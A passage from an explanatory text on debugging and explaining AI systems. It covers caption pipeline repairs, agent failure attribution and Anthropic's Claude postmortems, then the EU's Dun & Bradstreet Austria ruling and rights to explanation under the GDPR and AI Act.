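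The maps made people worse at this. In the first experiment, they picked the right option 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Many of them had worked under both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter second experiment with separate groups and the same 200 new pictures for both. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without.

In the second experiment, maps reduced participants' accuracy from 84% to 66% when the classifier had confused two things that look alike. People without maps could choose the option that most resembled the picture. Maps reduced accuracy by just as much, from 59% to 41%, when the classifier had probably relied on the background, for example by seeing a bathroom and answering "shower curtain". This is surprising, because heat maps had helped people notice the snow behind the wolves. But the experiment included only 18 pictures with this kind of background error,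 and participants had no chance to study the classifier's other answers first, as participants in Colin and colleagues' experiment had.

Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may have been inaccurate, particularly on pictures the classifier got wrong, or that a heat map may be a poor way to explain a mistake. They showed all five maps together, so one good map might have helped more.

### A caption produced in three stages

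When several models work in sequence, somebody also has to find out which one to repair. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that wrote captions for photographs in three stages:

1. A visual detector listed words that might describe the picture, with a score for each.
2. A language model used the words to write 500 likely captions, without access to the picture.
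3. A reranker compared the captions with the picture and chose the best.

One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had then built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. A better result at any of the three stages might have prevented the mistake, so it makes little sense to blame only one.

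Correcting an early stage can make the final caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". When people removed this word, the language model wrote about a person instead, because a teddy bear in glasses was too unlikely given its training data.

Nushi and colleagues therefore measured how each repair would affect the captions before anyone built it. They paid people online to do part of each component's job on 1,000 pictures. These workers corrected the detector's list of words. Without seeing the picture, they removed captions from the language model that were badly written or made no sense. They also chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers put each correction into the system, ran the remaining stages and asked people to rate the new captions.

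| Component that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Improvements to the reranker helped more than improvements to the detector, contrary to what the designers had expected. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, probably much less than months of work on the wrong component would have cost.

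The results show the value of a nearly perfect component, but not how hard it would be to build one. People who can see the picture are excellent at reranking captions, and software might achieve only a fraction of the improvement they produce, so Nushi and colleagues suggest testing partial corrections. Even the best reranker would have failed on about a fifth of the pictures, because none of their top ten captions was suitable.

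The method applies a counterfactual test to one stage at a time. It requires only that people can read what passes between the stages, not that they understand how any component works internally. A single network that turns a picture directly into a caption has no intermediate list of words to correct. In the biography classifier, Marks and colleagues had to use sparse autoencoders to create readable parts before they could remove any.

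### Describing when the captions fail

Simulated repairs show which component to improve, but a user may first need to know when to distrust a caption. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) developed Pandora, a set of methods for describing when captions fail. Pandora groups pictures by topic, then trains a small decision tree for each group to predict whether people will find a caption satisfactory. A person can read the tree's branches as conditions for failure.

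The trees can use the objects and activities in a picture, or signs of trouble within the system, such as a detector's low confidence. The table shows results for trees that use people's descriptions of the pictures' contents. The middle column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome for that topic.

| Topic | Satisfactory captions | Always predicting the common outcome | Decision tree |
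|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboarding | 75.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Kitchens | 58.6% | 58.6% | 76.7% |
| Men with phones, ties or hats | 45.5% | 54.5% | 67.5% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Vegetables | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trees were useful for snowboarding and kitchens but added almost nothing for trains. For vegetables, there were no failures to predict. Across all 30 topics, the trees were 75.6% accurate. A single tree for the whole collection was only 59.7% accurate, barely better than calling every caption satisfactory. Perfect accuracy was unattainable because individual raters agreed with the majority only 84.1% of the time.

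Trees based on the words the detector had listed did slightly better, at 78.6%, and require no human descriptions. The trees also exposed faults in the detector. It reported a cat in 20% of the pictures, although only 3.8% contained one. Among pictures that the system associated with baseball, the caption was usually wrong if the detector had also reported a kite. A developer could use this pattern to find the fault, and the system could warn users when the detector reports a kite at a baseball game.

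### Finding the failed step in an agent's work

Many language-model systems now consist of several agents that plan, search, write code and check one another's work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposed automatically identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 220 failed runs of three systems.

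They define the responsible step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact, the system can still recover when a second agent is assigned to check facts. If the second agent misses the error, the failure belongs to the second agent. This definition settles some arguments about blame, but even experts often disagreed about the exact step before they discussed the uncertain cases.

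A language model given a complete record of the run, including the instructions each agent received, identified the responsible component in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Given only the agents' outputs, it identified the component in 54% of cases and the step in 17%. Rerunning the system to test the suspected steps raised accuracy on the exact step to 33%. Users of such a system typically see even less than the agents' outputs, so they have little chance of identifying the step.

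*DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause of a failure by editing a message between agents and rerunning the system, much as Nushi and colleagues edited the detector's list. It edits only the coordinating agent's messages, so it cannot repair a failure caused by a missing tool.

These experiments need a proper comparison because agents do not behave the same way every time. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support assistant for supercomputer users, explains the problem. Suppose an assistant asks an unnecessary question in a random 40% of its attempts at each request, and an engineer collects 100 conversations in which it did so. The rate in this collection is 100%, but rerunning the conversations with no changes would lower it to about 40%, so a repair that also gives 40% has had no effect.

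One change to the real assistant's instructions reduced unnecessary questions, but it also made the assistant more likely to skip questions it should have asked. Counting only the unnecessary questions would not have revealed this.

### Faults outside the model

When a company's system goes wrong, the fault may lie outside its models. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. Many said that problems with interpretability arose after a model was in use, when they also had to understand the data and software around it. One described a colleague who had reused an old model's settings without checking them. The hard part was "figuring out which side has the problem" and then finding the right people to fix it.

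An explanation of the model could mislead people when the input data are wrong. If a faulty data feed reports every customer's income as zero, a feature attribution may correctly show that low income led to a refusal, and the model will have worked as its developers intended. The flat heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model was more helpful because it prompted the researchers to check how the database stored missing readings.

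Practitioners told Hong and colleagues that they lacked good tools for tracing a problem to its root cause. One had tried LIME and found it "highly volatile", with very different results from one run to the next. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews show that these problems occur but not how common they are.

### Complaints that led to repairs

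Two recent cases at Anthropic show how user reports can lead to repairs. In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. One fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change on 29 August.

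In 2025, another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A server setting caused this, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian to training data. The two faults might have looked much alike to a user.

The third fault sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. As with the teddy bear caption, improving one part of the system exposed a weakness in another.

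Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline in quality, and the early complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company writes that specific examples from users helped it isolate the faults.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, when users complained about the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, all in the software around the model.

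| Cause | Introduced | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

Internal tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Engineers confirmed the effect of the third change with a counterfactual test, removing lines from the instructions and measuring the results. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks.

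Users did not need an explanation of the model's reasoning to make a useful report in either case. However, these are a company's accounts of complaints it eventually acted on, so they do not show what share of reports leads to a repair.

Users may never report most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When they replaced the original answers with ones from three newer models, they found far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense.

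People who notice a fault may not know where to report it or what to include. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and many researchers did not know about the reporting channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offered. Longpre and colleagues built a form that requires only six answers and can send one report to several organisations.

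Developers said that to repair a fault, they need to know the model's name, its version and how the person was using it. Most existing reporting forms ask only for the name or leave the rest to an open-ended question. In the spring of 2026, faults affected people using Claude Opus 4.6 through Claude Code but not those using it directly through Anthropic's API, so a report that named only the model would have left out an important clue.

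## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Claude's users were paying customers, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to look into their complaints. A person who fails an automated credit check has much less influence over the company that calculated the score. European Union law gives that person a right to ask how the decision was made.

The leading case on the right to an explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

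CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK her score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

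That ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had complied, even though the agency had supplied nothing new. CK challenged this decision before a second court, which noticed that the information she had received suggested her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The agency seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one used to refuse her the contract.

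The second court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency should also provide other scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required.

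### What the agency had to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and clear about which data the company used, even if the company's system is complicated.

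The company also can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people use Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets them give their view of a fully automated decision and contest it. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The apartment-price experiments support the Court's view of complex formulas, because people who saw the eight-input formula predicted the model's prices less accurately than people who saw no formula. A formula as short as the CORELS rule list might be acceptable, since the judgment rules out only complex ones.

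As an alternative, the Court suggested telling the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the person the result of a counterfactual test. The Court left the Austrian court to decide whether that would be enough for CK.

The word "actually" in the Court's definition may be a problem for some post-hoc explanations. If a company explains its model with a simpler one that imitates it, the explanation may include principles that the real model never applied. The Court does not discuss such methods, but it requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it reached the result that counted against CK.

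### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

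This procedure could have helped Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the error on his COMPAS form, because an authority with the formula could have checked whether the error mattered. The authority could also check whether a company's explanation is true, which CK could not do from her own score. But it would need technical skill. The Austrian court had to appoint an expert just to work out what to ask for.

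### One refused applicant

Suppose a phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 60 on this invented formula:

score = 30 + 3 × (years at present address) + (monthly income in hundreds of euros) − 15 × (unpaid bills on record)

An applicant has lived at her address for four years, earns €2,000 a month and has one unpaid bill on record. Her score is 30 + 12 + 20 − 15 = 47, so the company refuses her. Any one of the three changes in the table would have been enough for the company to accept her.

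| Change | New score | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid bill | 62 | Have the record corrected, if she paid the bill |
| Five more years at the address | 62 | Argue that moving house is a poor sign of whether someone pays |
| €1,300 more income a month | 60 | Apply again if her income rises |

She can therefore correct wrong data, contest the decision or change her circumstances. The Court treated access to the data and an explanation of the decision as separate rights. A copy of the data might be enough for her to spot a bill she had paid. From the explanation, she would also learn that this entry decided the outcome, which gives her a good reason to spend time disputing it.

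A counterfactual explanation can also be true but unhelpful. Two more years at her address and €700 more income would together bring the applicant's score to exactly 60, but so would many other combinations. If the company mentioned only income, she might never learn that a mistaken bill had led to the refusal. The explanation also may not hold later, since she could wait five years and find that the company had changed its formula.

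The explanation is even less informative about how the company treats different groups. Suppose recent immigrants have lived at their present address for an average of two years and other applicants for ten. With the same incomes and payment records, immigrants would score 24 points lower on average. Every refused applicant could receive an accurate letter without learning of this difference. To find it, somebody would have to compare acceptance rates between the groups, as ProPublica compared error rates for COMPAS. The right to an explanation is better at exposing direct discrimination than discrimination through a proxy, because a company whose formula used ethnicity would have to disclose that.

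The company could make the comparison itself, but it would need to know each applicant's group, and EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened an exception to this restriction. Organisations that supply or use AI systems may now process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. However, the law firm Cuatrecasas points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that they don't have to look for bias.

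### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, in what US law calls an adverse action notice. As of 2025, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation entitled a refused applicant to the specific main reasons. A lender could not just say that the applicant had failed to reach its minimum score, but it did not have to explain how or why a factor had counted against the applicant. If the lender had used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also required it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant could then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. These duties applied whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

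The official commentary on the regulation allowed a lender to choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For a formula that adds up separate terms, this is the same calculation as the feature attributions for the loan formula. Suppose the phone company's average applicant has spent ten years at one address and earns €2,500 a month, and one applicant in five has an unpaid bill. The refused applicant's attributions are:

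- years at address: 3 × (4 − 10) = −18
- unpaid bills: −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12
- income: 20 − 25 = −5

A notice in this order would list her short time at the address first, although correcting the bill would be a much quicker way to get the contract. But the notice would probably also mention the bill, whereas a company required to give only one counterfactual could omit the bill. A useful letter would give both the main reasons and the changes that would have reversed the decision.

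### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains another right to an explanation. *Article 86*, whose current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

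Annex III lists these high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a person, such as a bank employee who has consulted a score, makes the final decision. It applies only where no other EU law already provides this right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

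The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus kept that general date (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026) and did not amend Article 86, so on paper the right has applied since August. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A company could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that if the Omnibus's drafters had wanted to postpone the article, they would have done so.

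The AI Act will apply to organisations using a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. According to Cuatrecasas, one lawfully marketed unit exempts later units of the same model. Read literally, the rule would let a bank use an old credit-scoring system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right would still apply to fully automated decisions.

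The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wants official guidelines that make Article 86 more useful. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it proposes that organisations explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that people who suspect a breach can take the explanation to a regulator. It also hopes that explanations will reveal discrimination, biased data or poor testing. But a right to the "main elements" of one decision may not reveal these problems. The refused immigrant in the phone example could receive everything Article 86 promises and still lack the figures needed to support a discrimination claim.

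### When explanations are less accurate for some groups

An explanation can also be less accurate for one group than for another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that use a simple model to imitate a black box, either around one case or across a whole dataset. They measured fidelity, which is how closely the simple model's outputs match the black box's. They tested four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on two kinds of black box and four datasets on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

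Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by race or sex. For disadvantaged groups, it was up to 21% lower than the overall average. Giving the groups more equal influence when fitting the simple models reduced these gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them. In simulations of people making decisions with such explanations, larger gaps could make the decisions less accurate for some groups than for others.

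They proved that these errors can distort what an explanation shows about fairness:

gap in explanation − gap in black box = average error in group 1 − average error in group 2

Here a gap is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. An error is the simple model's output minus the black box's output, where 1 means acceptance and 0 means refusal.

Suppose the black box accepts 60 of 100 people in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2, a gap of 20 points. The simple model matches it for everyone in group 1 but accepts ten people in group 2 whom the black box refused. Its acceptance rates are therefore 60% and 50%, a gap of only ten points. Its average errors are 0 for group 1 and 0.10 for group 2, and the difference between them accounts for the missing ten points. The simple model still matches the black box for 95% of people overall, which a company might reasonably advertise as excellent.

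If it also wrongly refused ten of the accepted people in group 2, the errors would cancel and the gap would return to the correct 20 points. But fidelity for that group would fall to 80%, so 20 of its 100 members would receive an explanation of the wrong outcome. An explanation method can therefore represent a group correctly on average while misleading many of its members.

A company can avoid this problem by running its real formula on changed data, as in the phone example, but the real formula may still not judge everyone in the same way. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural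 bias. Under their definition of fairness, people with the same relevant facts should receive the same explanations, whatever their group.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post-hoc explanation can certify that a model meets this standard, because records of past decisions do not show what the model would have done if the person's group, and nothing else, had been different. This is a good reason not to accept explanations as proof of fairness, but they can still be useful for finding particular faults. Popoola and Sheppard also want groups to be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, which they say no existing measure captures. For example, a clear letter in German may be of little use to an applicant who has just arrived in Austria.

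### Whether explanations lead to corrections

BEUC and the Court both treat an explanation as the basis for a challenge. People's views of automated decisions suggest they also want someone who can respond to it. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed hypothetical systems for credit scoring, hiring, policing and stroke diagnosis. The systems mainly traded accuracy against explanation, a right of appeal or human oversight.

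They saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They also cared about what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. A refused applicant who has just spent two years caring for a parent may understand the formula perfectly and still want somebody to make an exception. The GDPR's right to human intervention could make this possible, but only if the person who intervenes has the authority to change the result.

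There is little evidence on how often explanations lead to successful corrections. BEUC's paper makes a legal argument and gives no figures for corrected mistakes or reversed decisions. CK's experience is discouraging, because more than five years after she won a final ruling, the Court of Justice was still settling what explanation the agency owed her. The national court then had to decide the dispute, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). In March 2026, the Court ruled that a company may refuse a request for personal data made only to seek compensation, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*.

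A proper test would give some refused applicants a copy of their data and others both their data and an explanation, then count how many in each group found a mistake and got the decision reversed. It would also have to check whether the reversals were right, because in the experiment with professors and teachers, overriding the model more often did not make people more accurate.
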